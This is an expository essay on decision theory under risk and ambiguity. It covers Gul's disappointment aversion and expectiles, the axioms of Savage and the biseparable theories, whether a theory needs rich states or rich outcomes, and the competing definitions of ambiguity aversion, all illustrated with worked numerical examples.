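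Finding β first lets us compare the disappointment aversion of two people whose tastes differ. Suppose both prefer x to y. Person A is at least as disappointment averse as person B exactly when, for every bet xEy that A accepts in place of A's own midpoint of x and y, B also accepts the bet in place of B's own midpoint. The comparison doesn't use either person's utility function.

P(F) should be the same for every pair x and y, which is a testable prediction. But passing that test would not show that the person is disappointment averse in Gul's sense. A rank-dependent chooser passes it too, since the probability whose weight is ½ is the same whatever the prizes are. For the squared-chance chooser, that probability is about 0.707, so the procedure would give a β of about 1.41. The error would show up in a bet on heads, which would have a weight of about 0.29 under that β but has a weight of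 0.25 for this chooser. Even if one β fit all bets perfectly, the person could still be a rank-dependent chooser with exactly the weights P(E)/(1 + β(1 − P(E))). Only an act with three or more outcomes would separate the two theories, as the values of 35 and 37.5 do for the climber. Pesendorfer, in *Rank Dependent Disappointment Aversion*, describes preferences that have both a weighting function and β, and contain each theory as a special case.

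### The older route through betweenness

Gul's theory belongs to a class of theories from the 1980s that replace independence with a weaker condition called betweenness. If two lotteries are equally good, tossing a coin to decide between them must be just as good as either. To state the condition for acts, take an event Λ that is independent of f and g under P. Betweenness requires that

f ∼ g ⇒ fΛg ∼ f,

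where fΛg agrees with f on Λ and with g elsewhere.

Expectiled utility satisfies this because, for a fixed v, both sides of the balance equation are ordinary expectations, so if v balances both f and g, it balances any random choice between them. The squared-chance rule violates it. Under that rule, a coin bet on 100 or 0 is worth 25, but a second coin toss between that bet and a sure 25 is worth only 18.75.

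By the paper's Theorem 8, when P is nonatomic, a probabilistically sophisticated maxmin preference satisfies betweenness if and only if it is expectiled utility with β ≥ 0. The proof translates the preference into a risk measure, as used in finance, and applies Johanna Ziegel's 2016 result that expectiles are the only coherent risk measures that depend only on the distribution and satisfy betweenness. So for people who meet both of the conditions we began with, disappointment hedging is equivalent to ambiguity hedging and betweenness together, even though betweenness is about indifference to randomising and has no obvious connection with disappointment.

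Betweenness also cannot do the work without the hedging axiom. Suppose someone balances squared elation against squared disappointment, so that v solves

E[((u(f) − v)⁺)²] = E[((v − u(f))⁺)²].

This person meets both conditions and satisfies betweenness. With ten equally likely tickets, a bet that pays utility 100 on one ticket and 0 otherwise is worth 25, because 0.1 × 75² = 0.9 × 25². An equal mixture of the ten such bets gives 10 for sure, so mixing makes the person worse off. Mixing can also make the person better off. A bet that pays 100 on every ticket except one is worth 75, and an equal mixture of the ten such bets gives 90 for sure. So the person is neither a maxmin chooser nor a maxmax chooser, who goes by the highest expected utility over a set of probabilities. Raising elation and disappointment to any other positive power, and allowing a constant multiple on one side, gives a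 family of such preferences. Statisticians call the resulting values Lᵖ-quantiles, and only the first power gives expectiles.

Gul and Pesendorfer (2023), in *Lorenz Expected Utility Theory*, reach the same family starting from lotteries over money. They credit the family to notes by Klaus Nehring and prove that it contains every preference that satisfies betweenness and has a cardinal utility in a sense close to invariant biseparability. Adding a hedging axiom leaves exactly Gul's preferences with β ≥ 0. A 2026 version replaces the hedging axiom with a dislike of risk measured in units of utility.

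Their formula for Gul's theory multiplies expected utility by a discount for inequality between outcomes. Let L(ω) be the share of total utility that comes from the worst fraction ω of the chances. This is the Lorenz curve, which economists usually apply to incomes. The discount is the lowest value of

(1 + βL(ω)) / (1 + βω)

over all ω between 0 and 1. For climbing, the worst third of the chances gives none of the utility, and the worst two-thirds give a third of it. With β = 1, the ratio is therefore 0.75 at ω = 1/3 and 0.8 at ω = 2/3. The lower of these turns the expected utility of 50 into 37.5. The higher one gives 40, which is what climbing was worth when Nature doubled the odds of a busy or ordinary week. Each ω corresponds to Nature distorting the odds of the worst fraction ω of the chances, so the formula is a translation of the maxmin form into the language of distributions. The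 translation loses the information about which states disappoint, and with it the axiom of disappointment hedging.

### Dropping the invariances

In Theorem 4, invariant biseparability supplies both the mixtures and the two invariances of I. If the mixtures come from another source, the invariances need not be assumed. Theorem 10 starts from a given way of mixing outcomes, a continuous u that averages under it, and any I that is monotone, continuous and gives every constant profile its own value. For these more general preferences, probabilistic sophistication and disappointment hedging again both hold if and only if I is an expectile with β ≥ 0.

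Disappointment hedging already constrains mixtures with constants. Let x be a certainty equivalent of f. A constant act disappoints in no state, so the axiom applies to x and any other constant k. Mixing k with f must therefore be at least as good as mixing k with x. If we replace k with an act that is almost constant but slightly worse in the states where f disappoints, the axiom gives the opposite ranking, and continuity carries that ranking over to k. So the two mixtures are equally good, which is certainty independence for equal mixtures. The other invariances follow from additivity.

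The axiom rules out caution that depends on the stakes, as the threshold bettor from the previous section shows. That person values a coin bet at the lower of its average payoff and 10 dollars plus its squared-chance value, so they find "100 or 0" as good as a sure 35 dollars. Suppose we mix bets by averaging their dollar payoffs, and let h pay 1 dollar on heads and 0 on tails. Both h and the large bet disappoint on tails, so the axiom requires that mixing h with the bet be no better than mixing it with 35 dollars. But the first mixture is "50.50 or 0", worth about 22.60 dollars to the threshold bettor, and the second is "18 or 17.50", worth 17.75. The threshold bettor violates the axiom because they become less cautious when the stakes are halved.

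The axiom is simpler still when outcomes are amounts of utility. Theorem 6 assumes that the ranking is complete, transitive, monotone, continuous and probabilistically sophisticated, and otherwise requires only that when f ∼ g, adding f to a holding h that disappoints in the same states as f is no better than adding g to h. For example, if the farmer with a barley field has utility linear in sacks and β = 1, a second barley field raises the value of the farm from about 4.7 sacks to about 9.3, while a wheat field, which is exactly as good on its own, raises it to 12.

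### A learning rule with the same value

The same number comes from a simple model of trial-and-error learning. Suppose a rat presses a button many times and each time gets a random amount of juice, drawn independently from the same distribution. After each press, the rat's estimate of the button's value moves towards the amount received by a fraction of the difference, called the step size, which is multiplied by 1 + β when the juice falls short of the estimate. Theorem 7 states that for any β > −1 and bounded rewards, the estimate converges with probability 1 to the expectile of the reward, provided the step sizes have an infinite sum and their squares a finite one. At the expectile, the average upward and downward pushes are equal. With equally likely rewards of 0, 50 and 100 and β = 1, the expectile is 37.5, where both average pushes are 25 times the step size. The model has some support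 from neuroscience. Dopamine neurons fire more when a reward is better than expected and less when it is worse, and a 2004 study by Michael Frank and colleagues found that patients with Parkinson's disease learned more from bad outcomes when off their medication and more from good ones when on it. Learning is therefore a possible origin for β, but the theorem applies to someone who has met the same reward many times, unlike a novelist sending out a first manuscript.

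### What the theory takes as given

The balance equation and the maxmin formula hold for any act with a finite expected utility, whatever the outcomes are, but the axioms of Theorem 4 cover only simple acts and need a connected space of outcomes. In the sports example, the person must therefore be able to rank experiences that vary gradually from a perfect climb to a wasted afternoon. In the novelist example, a publisher either accepts or rejects the manuscript, so we have to add outcomes, such as amounts of money that come with the decision, before the axioms can identify β.

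Theorem 4 also takes the probability P as given, whereas Savage, and later Machina and Schmeidler, started with bare states and derived P from choices. Probabilistic sophistication in Theorem 4 therefore means that the person's preferences respect that particular P. One may interpret P as the person's own belief, but the axioms do not derive it, and the elicitation of β works only if the experimenter knows P(F). If there are finitely many states, they must also be equally likely. A cook who gives the sixth egg a 0.9 chance of being good therefore needs at least ten states instead of two, with a good egg in nine of every ten.

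## Which must be rich, the states or the outcomes?

Savage's theorem needs infinitely many states. The biseparable theorems work with as few as two, but the cook's six outcomes are too few for them. A choice shows only whether one act is better than another, worse, or just as good. To turn such comparisons into numbers, we need something that we can adjust in small steps until two acts match. In Savage's theorem we adjust the event while holding the prizes fixed, and in the biseparable theorems we do the reverse.

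### Five horses and no probability

Suppose that one of five horses will win a race, and that the only outcomes are getting a prize and getting nothing. Every act is then a bet on some set of horses, so a person's preferences amount to a ranking of these sets by how likely the person thinks each is to contain the winner. Bruno de Finetti listed conditions that a ranking must meet if it comes from a probability. It must be complete and transitive, no set may rank below the empty set, the set of all five horses must rank above the empty set, and adding the same horses to two sets that contain none of them must not change their order. De Finetti conjectured that these conditions were also sufficient.

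Charles Kraft, John Pratt and Abraham Seidenberg refuted the conjecture in 1959. *Belief as Willingness to Bet* (van Eijck and Renne, 2014) gives the four comparisons used in the counterexample.

| Less likely winner | More likely winner |
|---|---|
| c | a or b |
| b or d | a or c |
| a or e | b or c |
| a, b or c | d or e |

No probability fits all four comparisons. Both columns contain a, b and c twice and d and e once, so their total probabilities are equal, but the comparisons require the left total to be smaller.

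De Finetti's conditions can still hold, as we can see if we give the horses chances of 7, 20, 25, 11 and 37 per cent. The first three comparisons are then 25 against 27, 31 against 32, and 44 against 45. The fourth is the wrong way round, at 52 against 48. But no other set of horses has a chance between 48 and 52 per cent, so these two sets are adjacent in the ranking and we can swap them without violating transitivity. The swap also preserves the condition about adding horses, because the two sets have no horse in common and together include all five, so there is no horse that we could add to both or remove from both.

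A person with this ranking satisfies P1 to P5. Kraft, Pratt and Seidenberg also found the missing condition, and Dana Scott restated it algebraically in 1964. It applies to any two equally long lists of events in which each state occurs as many times in one list as in the other. If no event in the first list is likelier than its partner in the second, then each event must be exactly as likely as its partner. Transitivity follows from the case of three pairs (A with B, B with C, and C with A), and de Finetti's condition about adding horses follows from the case of two. The ranking in the race violates the case of four. With finitely many states, we need the condition for lists of every length, so *Probing the Quantitative-Qualitative Divide in Probabilistic Reasoning* (2023) describes it as an infinite list of axioms.

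One can defend these axioms with a trading argument. The person would pay a little to swap each bet in the left column for its partner, but the four bets on the right together pay exactly what the four on the left do, so making all four swaps would lose money. This argument assumes that someone who would make each swap on its own would also make all four together. People who care how their bets combine, as the Ellsberg chooser does, need not.

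Even when some probability fits the comparisons, a finite set of states does not determine it. Before the exchange, the probabilities of any two sets of horses differed by at least one percentage point, so moving a tenth of a point from one horse to another would not change any comparison.

### What rich states buy

P6 removes both problems. Suppose the person can also bet on combinations of the race with any number of coin tosses. If their preferences over all these bets satisfy P1 to P6, a unique probability represents them, including their ranking of the sets of horses. So if someone holds the ranking above, their preferences over bets that combine horses with coins must violate one of the axioms.

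The states need not form a continuum. Savage assumed that the union of any sequence of events is an event, although he found this peculiar in a theory that adds probabilities only over finitely many events. Gaifman and Liu (2018), in *A Simpler and More Realistic Subjective Decision Theory*, prove that P6 yields a unique probability without this assumption. For example, the events that depend on finitely many tosses of a fair coin are enough, and there are only countably many of them. None of them has a probability of exactly one third, but some come as close to it as we like. Gaifman and Liu also show that whenever a probability fits a finite set of states, we can split the states further until P6 holds.

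Savage can allow any outcomes because he assumes rich states, and so can Machina and Schmeidler. In 1987 Itzhak Gilboa used rich states to derive Choquet expected utility, which Schmeidler had based on lotteries with known chances. Abdellaoui and Wakker report that Gilboa replaced P2 and P4 with a single new axiom. Gilboa's capacity is as finely divisible as Savage's probability, and he also allows any outcomes.

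Two outcomes are not enough to determine Gilboa's capacity, however. If a person can only win or lose, squaring every weight ρ(E) leaves all choices unchanged. A third outcome with a utility halfway between the other two fixes the scale of the weights. An act that gives the best outcome on A, the middle one on B and the worst one elsewhere is then worth the average of ρ(A) and ρ(A ∪ B), so any bet exactly as good as this act must be on an event with that average weight.

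Abdellaoui and Wakker replace P6, which requires the states to be finely divisible, with two weaker conditions. The first rules out infinite sequences of disjoint, equally likely events that matter. The second, solvability, requires that if raising the outcome on an event B from y to x turns an act from worse than g to better than g, then raising it on only some part of B makes the act exactly as good as g. Roughly, this means probability must be at least as finely graded as utility. For example, the conditions hold when all outcomes and probabilities are rational numbers and utility is linear, although P6 and Savage's union assumption do not both hold in that case.

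Solvability allows a race among five equally likely horses if there are only two levels of outcome, but not if there is a third. Suppose an act gives the worst outcome if horse a wins. Raising that outcome to the middle one gives an act that lies between the original and the act that raises it to the best one. Solvability then requires a part of "a wins" on which raising the outcome to the best one would be exactly as good as raising it to the middle one on all of "a wins", and a single state has no such part. Abdellaoui and Wakker say that a different solvability condition would allow equally spaced utilities. Small problems with several unevenly spaced outcomes, like the cook's, still need extra states.

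### What rich outcomes buy

In biseparable theory, one event whose weight lies strictly between 0 and 1 is enough to find preference midpoints, and each further bet then gives the weight of another event. The theory therefore needs no coin tosses, and the five horses may have any chances of winning.

This approach allows the ranking that no probability represents. Suppose a Choquet chooser's weights are the percentages above, except that "d or e" has weight 0.52 and "a, b or c" has 0.48. These weights form a capacity, and this person's bets on the race follow the ranking exactly. With a continuum of prizes, we could measure all of these weights. Rich outcomes therefore provide numbers for a wider range of people than rich states do, but the numbers need not be probabilities. To get an additive probability, we need a further axiom, such as full independence.

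"General outcomes" in this theory means outcomes of any kind, provided that they form a continuum. The cook can meet this requirement by adding money to each omelet, if every outcome is exactly as good as some amount of money combined with one fixed omelet. We can then replace each outcome with the equivalent combination, and by dominance no act becomes better or worse. But this assumes that money can make up for any spoiled omelet. The same assumption is much less reasonable for the novelist, who may feel that no amount of money makes up for a rejected manuscript.

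### Outcomes that cannot happen

Both camps usually assume that for every outcome there is a constant act that gives it in every state. Gaifman and Liu object that most outcomes are possible only in some states. A traveller can arrive by plane only if the flight leaves, but the constant act for "arrived by plane" would give that outcome even when the airline has cancelled the flight. Likewise, the cook must rank an act that makes a good six-egg omelet out of five good eggs and a rotten one. Gaifman and Liu grant that the cook can imagine such a miracle, but they object that the cook must take it seriously enough to weigh it against real possibilities.

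They show that two constant acts are enough, as long as one is better than the other. Suppose someone can go to the cinema or do laundry whatever happens, but can swim only if there is water nearby. We give laundry a utility of 0 and the cinema a utility of 1. Bets between the cinema and laundry determine the person's probabilities in the usual way. Suppose the probability of water is 0.6, and the person finds "a swim if there is water, laundry otherwise" exactly as good as "the cinema if there is water and a fair coin lands heads, laundry otherwise". The second act gives the cinema with probability 0.3, so a swim has utility 0.3/0.6 = 0.5, and we can work this out without asking the person to imagine a swim without water.

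The method covers simple acts, and outcomes that some available act gives on an event that matters. Savage had resisted restricting his theory to finitely many outcomes, because the argument for doing so would also make infinite sets irrelevant to applied mathematics. Gaifman and Liu reply that his theory, as a foundation for subjective probability, needs to cover only choices among finitely many options with finitely many outcomes.

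But the repair depends on expected utility. The Allais chooser squares known chances, so if a swim has utility 0.5, the first act is worth 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18. A chance of about 0.42 of going to the cinema is equally good, and dividing that chance by 0.6 gives the swim a utility of about 0.71 instead of 0.5.

The objection is more serious for rich-outcome theories, because they use constant acts to state their axioms as well as to measure utility. Certainty equivalents are constant acts, and every preference midpoint depends on certainty equivalents. Disappointment hedging also relies on constant acts. To decide whether a cancelled flight is a disappointment, the traveller must compare the original plan with being stranded at the airport in every state, including those where the plane leaves on time.

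A similar repair may be possible if money is available in every state. We could measure utility on amounts of money, then find the amount that could replace the swim in every state with water without making the act better or worse. That amount would have to be the same whatever the act gives in the other states. Dominance guarantees this only for outcomes that have constant acts, so we would need to assume it separately.

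### Must the probability come from choices?

*Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* describes its setting as a "Savage framework augmented with a reference probability P". The options are Savage's acts, but the probability is given before any choices, as in von Neumann and Morgenstern.

If the states are rich, however, Machina and Schmeidler's axioms let us derive P from choices. Expectiled utility with a nonatomic P satisfies P1, P3, P4*, P5 and P6, since its value rises whenever an outcome improves on an event with positive probability and changes only slightly when an outcome changes on an event with very low probability. We can therefore start without a probability on the states and impose these five axioms, which yield a unique P. Neither invariant biseparability nor disappointment hedging involves P, so we can add both unchanged, and the disappointment theorem then gives u and β.

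The axioms yield a probability that is additive over finitely many events, but a standard probability space also requires additivity over infinite sequences of events. Abdellaoui and Wakker state a condition that ensures the latter. It requires that if x ≻ y, the act f is better than y, and the events A₁, A₂, … shrink to the empty set, then f is better than xAᵢy for some i.

P6 fails when there are finitely many states, but we can then use Chew and Sagi's test of exchangeability. If the person is always willing to exchange the outcomes of any two of the n states, each state has probability 1/n. Adding P3 gives stochastic dominance.

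When P is derived, an experimenter can measure β without telling the person any probabilities. The experimenter finds three events that together cover all the states and that the person regards as exchangeable. If the person finds the midpoint of two prizes as good as getting the better prize on two of these events and the worse prize on the third, then β = 1.

Taking P as given is therefore convenient, at least for people who are probabilistically sophisticated. Deriving P from P6 and measuring u from midpoints requires both rich states and rich outcomes. Taking P as given does not help with someone who makes the Ellsberg choices, because no P fits their bets.

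### Borrowing part of the scale

In *Choquet rank-dependent utility with an exogenous unambiguous source* (2025), Van Oosten and Wang assume a finely divisible probability only for a "source" of events, such as the spins of a roulette wheel. The matching probability of an event is the known chance of winning at which a bet on the wheel is exactly as good as a bet on the event. If someone finds a bet on black from Ellsberg's urn as good as a bet on the wheel with a 0.2 chance of winning, the matching probability of black is 0.2.

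Van Oosten and Wang value acts by the Choquet formula, with ρ(E) = g(ν(E)), where ν(E) is the matching probability of E and g is how the person distorts known chances. If g squares its input, black has weight 0.04, while red, whose known chance is 1/3, has weight 0.11. This person can therefore make Ellsberg's choices with the urn and Allais's choices with the wheel. Their axioms guarantee that matching probabilities exist. A 2025 derivation by the philosopher Lara Buchak needs no given probability, but it takes the existence of matching probabilities as an axiom.

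This works well in laboratories, which can provide a wheel, but less well for the novelist, because the outcomes are real numbers and the observer must specify in advance which events belong to the source.

The source's probabilities can also come from the person's own beliefs. Variational preferences have a purely subjective derivation that divides uncertainty into two stages. The first stage has finitely many states, and the second is finely divisible. For acts that depend only on the second stage, the person follows expected utility with a subjective probability. To mix two acts, we average events instead of outcomes. If event A is likelier than event C, we move part of A to C until the two are equally likely. Any event as likely as these is an average of A and C.

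For example, in a small version of Ellsberg's urn, ball 1 is red, and balls 2 and 3 are each yellow or black. The first stage determines the colours, and the second is a draw in which each ball is equally likely.

| Colours of balls 2 and 3 | Yellow wins with | Black wins with | Red wins with |
|---|---|---|---|
| both yellow | 2 or 3 | none | 1 |
| 2 yellow, 3 black | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 black, 3 yellow | 3 | 2 | 1 |
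| both black | none | 2 or 3 | 1 |

In every row, yellow and black have one winning ball on average and red has exactly one, so the bet on red is an average of the other two bets. If the person finds a bet on yellow as good as a bet on black, a taste for hedging makes the bet on red at least as good as either. The outcomes can be anything, and no probability is given. But the observer has to decide which uncertainty belongs to which stage, and expected utility must hold at the second stage, which excludes the Allais chooser.

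A more ambitious theory, from 2024, classifies events by how the person treats them. An event is perfectly unambiguous if the sure-thing principle holds for it. Events are perfectly ambiguous if the person has no specific knowledge about them and is willing to swap their outcomes; such events count as equally likely. All other events are combinations of these two kinds. The probability of an event A splits into two parts, P(A) = Q(A, A) + Q(A, not A), where Q(A, not A) measures ambiguity. The value of an act with outcome xᵢ on Eᵢ is the sum of u(xᵢ, xⱼ)Q(Eᵢ, Eⱼ) over all i and j. Here u(x, x) is the ordinary utility of x, and for someone who dislikes ambiguity, u(x, y) is lower than the average of u(x, x) and u(y, y).

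In Ellsberg's urn with 90 balls, the theory can give black a probability of 1/3, split into two parts of 1/6. Suppose winning has an ordinary utility of 1, losing has 0, and the mixed utility of the two is 0.4, below their average. A bet on black is then worth 1/6 + 2 × 0.4 × 1/6 = 0.3, and a bet on red is worth 0.33. Black-or-yellow is worth 0.67 and red-or-yellow 0.63, so the person prefers red to black and black-or-yellow to red-or-yellow, as in Ellsberg's example.

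The theory allows arbitrary outcomes but needs a rich set of states. It imposes no structure on the states in advance, but two of its axioms do. One is a version of P6 for perfectly unambiguous events, and the other requires a perfectly ambiguous event that is exactly as likely as its complement. The theory also gives up Savage's link between belief and betting, since the person prefers a bet on red to a bet on black although the two colors are equally likely under P.

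| Theory | States | Outcomes | Given in advance | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Savage | finely divisible | any, at least two levels | nothing | P, u, expected utility |
| Machina and Schmeidler | finely divisible | any, at least two levels | nothing | P, ranking of lotteries |
| Gilboa | finely divisible | any, at least three levels | nothing | ρ, u, Choquet expected utility |
| Abdellaoui and Wakker | about as fine as the outcomes | any, at least two levels | nothing | P, u, expected utility |
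| Gaifman and Liu | finely divisible, countably many suffice | any, two available in every state | nothing | P, u, expected utility for simple acts |
| Ghirardato and colleagues | two or more | a continuum | nothing | u, ρ, I |
| *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* | finely divisible, or finitely many and equally likely | a continuum | P | u, β |
| Van Oosten and Wang | a finely divisible source | real numbers | P on the source | u, g, matching probabilities |
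| Two-stage variational preferences | finite first stage, finely divisible second | any | the two stages | P on the second stage, u, penalties |
| Probability decomposition | finely divisible unambiguous events and some ambiguous ones | any | nothing | P, Q, u(x, y) |

### Testing axioms without a fine scale

All these theorems assume that we know a person's preferences over every act, but in practice we observe only a few choices. Caradonna and Chambers (2024), in *Revealed Invariant Preference*, ask whether such choices are consistent with some complete preference that satisfies a given set of axioms. The axioms they cover include certainty independence, and they make no assumption about how rich the set of options is.

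Choices can be inconsistent with certainty independence even when they contain no cycle. Suppose a person has never chosen between acts f and g, but strictly prefers ½f + ½x to ½g + ½y, and ½f + ½y to ½g + ½x, where x and y are sure outcomes. If g were at least as good as f, certainty independence would make ½g + ½y at least as good as ½f + ½y, and ½g + ½x at least as good as ½f + ½x. These rankings would form a cycle with the two choices, so f must be better than g. If two similar choices with other sure outcomes imply that g is better than f, no preference that satisfies certainty independence fits all four choices.

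Caradonna and Chambers give a general test for such hidden cycles. It shows whether the axioms can hold, without identifying u or the weights. For certainty independence, they use mixtures of lotteries with known chances. To run the test with subjective mixtures, we would first have to find the preference midpoints, and the standard way to guarantee that they exist is to assume a continuum of outcomes.

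## Does probabilistic sophistication mean the absence of ambiguity?

It is debatable whether someone whose choices reveal a probability P sees no ambiguity, or at least does not mind it. The Allais chooser, for example, weights every probability p as p², so a bet that gives utility 1 if a fair coin lands heads and 0 otherwise is worth 0.25 to them. We could call this pessimism about risk or dislike of ambiguity.

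Epstein (1999), in *A Definition of Uncertainty Aversion*, treats every probabilistically sophisticated person as ambiguity neutral. Ghirardato and Marinacci (1997), in *Ambiguity Made Precise*, call only expected utility maximisers ambiguity neutral. The definition matters because economists have attributed features of asset prices and strategic behaviour to ambiguity aversion, and Epstein argues that nobody can support such claims without a satisfactory definition of it.

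### Two benchmarks

Both definitions follow the theory of risk aversion. In that theory, one person is more risk averse than another if the first chooses a sure outcome over an act whenever the second does. A person is risk averse if they are more risk averse than someone who cares only about the average payoff. To adapt this to ambiguity, we must decide which acts are unambiguous and who counts as ambiguity neutral.

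Ghirardato and Marinacci assume that only constant acts are obviously free of ambiguity for everyone. One person is more ambiguity averse than another if they have the same utility function, up to origin and unit, and the first prefers a constant act x to an act f whenever the second does. The condition on utility keeps ordinary risk aversion from being counted as ambiguity aversion. A person is ambiguity averse if they are more ambiguity averse than some expected-utility maximiser, ambiguity loving if they are less ambiguity averse than some expected-utility maximiser, and ambiguity neutral if they are both averse and loving.

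A biseparable preference with value V is ambiguity averse if some probability P satisfies EU_P(f) ≥ V(f) for every act f, and ambiguity loving if some probability Q satisfies EU_Q(f) ≤ V(f) for every f. An ambiguity-neutral preference is both, so P(E) ≥ Q(E) for every event E. Applying the same inequality to the complement of E gives P(E) ≤ Q(E), so P = Q and V is expected utility.

Epstein instead starts with a list of unambiguous events, such as the results of spinning a wheel with known odds. The list must contain S, the complement of every event on it, and the union of any two disjoint events on it. Person A is more ambiguity averse than person B if, for every act f and every act h that depends only on listed events, A prefers h to f whenever B does. Any probabilistically sophisticated preference can serve as the benchmark. If A is more ambiguity averse than B by this definition, they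 must rank all unambiguous acts the same way, so they have the same attitude to risk.

Every probabilistically sophisticated person is then neutral to ambiguity. The converse holds if the list is rich, meaning that whenever a listed event A is as good to bet on as some event E, every part of E is as good to bet on as some listed part of A.

The best argument for Epstein's benchmark is that a probabilistically sophisticated person turns every act into a lottery, so all uncertainty is risk to them. How they value lotteries is a separate matter. The tickets in Allais's examples have known chances, so it seems wrong to define ambiguity in a way that makes it the cause of people's choices among them.

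Epstein's definition also gives sensible answers for Ellsberg's urn. Let the list contain red and black-or-yellow, and suppose someone reverses the usual choices, preferring to bet on black rather than red, and on red-or-yellow rather than black-or-yellow. If this person were ambiguity averse, some P would give an event a higher probability than a listed event whenever the person preferred to bet on it. The first choice would then imply P(black) > P(red) and the second P(red) > P(black), so this person is not ambiguity averse. The usual choices meet the requirement with a probability of 1/3 for each colour.

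Ghirardato and Marinacci's best argument is that their definition doesn't need a list of unambiguous acts. In many problems, only constant acts are obviously unambiguous, and Epstein's definition then classifies almost everyone as ambiguity neutral. Suppose there are finitely many states, and a Choquet chooser gives every event other than the impossible and certain ones a weight strictly between 0 and 1. Some probabilistically sophisticated people are so optimistic that they give all these events weights near 1, and others are so pessimistic that they give them weights near 0. The Choquet chooser is more averse than the optimists and less averse than the pessimists, and is therefore neutral under Epstein's definition.

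Their example has two urns, each with 100 red and black balls. The first holds at least 40 balls of each colour and the second at least 10. Someone who gives each colour a weight equal to its guaranteed share, 0.4 or 0.1, seems plainly averse to ambiguity. But if only constant acts are taken to be unambiguous, this person is ambiguity neutral under Epstein's definition.

### The person who squares every chance

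Under Ghirardato and Marinacci's definition, the Allais chooser is ambiguity averse, because squaring chances never raises the value of an act above its expected utility under P. For an ambiguity-averse person, they count an event as unambiguous if its weight and its complement's weight sum to 1. For the Allais chooser, p² + (1 − p)² equals 1 only if p is 0 or 1, so even heads on a fair coin is ambiguous. Under the definition of Epstein and Zhang, who share Epstein's benchmark, every event is unambiguous for this person.

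Ghirardato and Marinacci defend their view with an example in which a person with linear utility bets on an urn of red and black balls in unknown proportions and gives each colour a weight of 1/4. This person may think each colour has probability 1/2 and square that probability to get the weight, or may value bets with known chances by expected utility but distrust this urn. We cannot tell which from bets on this urn alone.

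We can use a wheel with known odds to test for ambiguity. We find a part of the wheel that a person finds as good to bet on as red, then compare a bet on the rest of the wheel with a bet on black. The table shows the results for three people.

| Person | Value of a known chance p | Value of red | Part of wheel as good as red | Value of the rest of the wheel | Value of black |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
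| Squares every chance | p² | 0.25 | 1/2 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Distrusts only the urn | p | 0.25 | 1/4 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Does both | p² | 0.16 | 0.4 | 0.36 | 0.16 |

The first person finds a bet on black as good as a bet on the rest of the wheel, so caution about chances explains all their choices. The other two prefer to bet on the rest of the wheel, which is inconsistent with any single probability. A colour's matching probability is the known chance that a person finds as good as a bet on that colour. The matching probabilities of red and black sum to 1 for the first person, 0.5 for the second and 0.8 for the third.

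Ghirardato and Marinacci accept that a person who passes this test is intuitively neutral. They concede that their own measure mixes caution about chances with dislike of ambiguity, and suggest "chance aversion" as another name for it. They keep the name "ambiguity aversion" because they think ambiguity is a compelling reason to depart from expected utility and other documented reasons are less compelling. That is a view about which departures are reasonable, not evidence of why the Allais chooser departs.

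The two sides still disagree about whether an observer can know that the wheel is unambiguous. Suppose a forecaster puts the chance of rain at one half, and a listener values a bet on rain at 0.25. The listener may trust the forecast but square the probability when valuing the bet, or may distrust the forecast. Ghirardato and Marinacci doubt that any definition based only on preferences over acts can tell these cases apart. Epstein and Zhang admit that their approach assumes an answer, namely that a probabilistically sophisticated person values the lottery an act yields exactly as they would value the same lottery with announced odds. They defend this on the grounds that economists normally assume an expected-utility maximiser uses the same utility function for subjective and announced probabilities.

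### Priors built from one probability

A maxmin formula does not by itself show that a person perceives ambiguity. The Allais chooser's priors give heads any probability from 1/4 to 3/4, but we can construct them from P alone, just as we can for a disappointment-averse person. The priors therefore need not reflect doubt about the coin.

Ghirardato and Marinacci's results suggest a way to interpret a maxmin chooser's priors without attributing doubt to the chooser. The set D consists of exactly those probabilities under which an expected-utility maximiser with the same u would value every act at least as highly as the chooser does. If D includes a prior that gives heads 1/4, the chooser never values an act above its expected utility under that prior, but need not believe that the probability of heads might be 1/4.

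Some maxmin choosers even make the reverse of Ellsberg's choices. Epstein gives an example with Choquet weights on the three-colour urn.

| Red | Black | Yellow | Black or yellow | Red or black | Red or yellow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/12 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

The weights satisfy Schmeidler's condition, so this person evaluates each bet by the worst prior in a set. But they would rather bet on black than on red, and on red-or-yellow than on black-or-yellow. Epstein concludes that the maxmin form does not imply ambiguity aversion. Ghirardato and Marinacci reply that the person is averse but does not regard red as unambiguous, since the weights on red and on black-or-yellow sum to only 5/12. Bets on a wheel would help here too, by showing how the person treats known chances. If they also gave a known 1/3 chance a weight of 1/12, black would match a known chance above 1/3, and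 they would favour the unknown colours while being very cautious about known chances.

Priors are better evidence of ambiguity when they all agree on the events with known odds. Epstein proves that a maxmin chooser with such priors is ambiguity averse. Any of the priors can serve as the benchmark, because it gives every unambiguous act the same value as the chooser does, and every other act at least as high a value. So if an unambiguous act has a higher value than some other act under the benchmark, the chooser prefers it too. Marinacci's collapse result implies that such a chooser is probabilistically sophisticated only if they maximise expected utility. The two definitions therefore no longer conflict for a person whose priors agree about a wheel but differ about an urn.

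### Probability on some events but not others

Epstein's list comes from the observer. Epstein and Zhang derive it from the person's choices. In their definition, an event T is unambiguous if, for all disjoint events A and B outside T, all outcomes x, y, z and z′ and all acts h,

xAyBzTh ≿ yAxBzTh ⇒ xAyBz′Th ≿ yAxBz′Th,

and the same holds with T replaced by its complement. In words, what T pays must not affect whether the person would rather have x on A and y on B, or the reverse. Yellow fails this test for someone who makes Ellsberg's usual choices, because raising the prize on yellow from 0 to 1 reverses the preference between red and black.

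If a person's preferences satisfy P3 and some further axioms, including one that ensures a supply of small unambiguous events, then there is a unique probability on the unambiguous events, and the person is probabilistically sophisticated about acts that depend only on those events. Apart from P3, the theorem places almost no restrictions on choices among ambiguous acts.

Two events can be unambiguous even when their overlap is ambiguous. Suppose an urn holds 100 red, black, yellow and white balls, of which exactly 50 are red or black and exactly 50 are black or yellow. The probability of drawing a red or black ball is one half, as is that of drawing a black or yellow ball, but the number of black balls could be anything from 0 to 50. Savage's proof divides events by taking their overlaps, so theorists had to rework it for collections of events that don't include all their overlaps.

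In *Subjective Probabilities on “Small” Domains*, Kopylov does this with a weaker structure, which he calls a mosaic. A mosaic contains S and the complement of each of its events. It also contains the union of any two of its disjoint events if we can divide the remaining states into events of the mosaic. Kopylov shows that this structure follows from the definition of an unambiguous event without further axioms. His proof also avoids the infinite unions of events that Savage needed.

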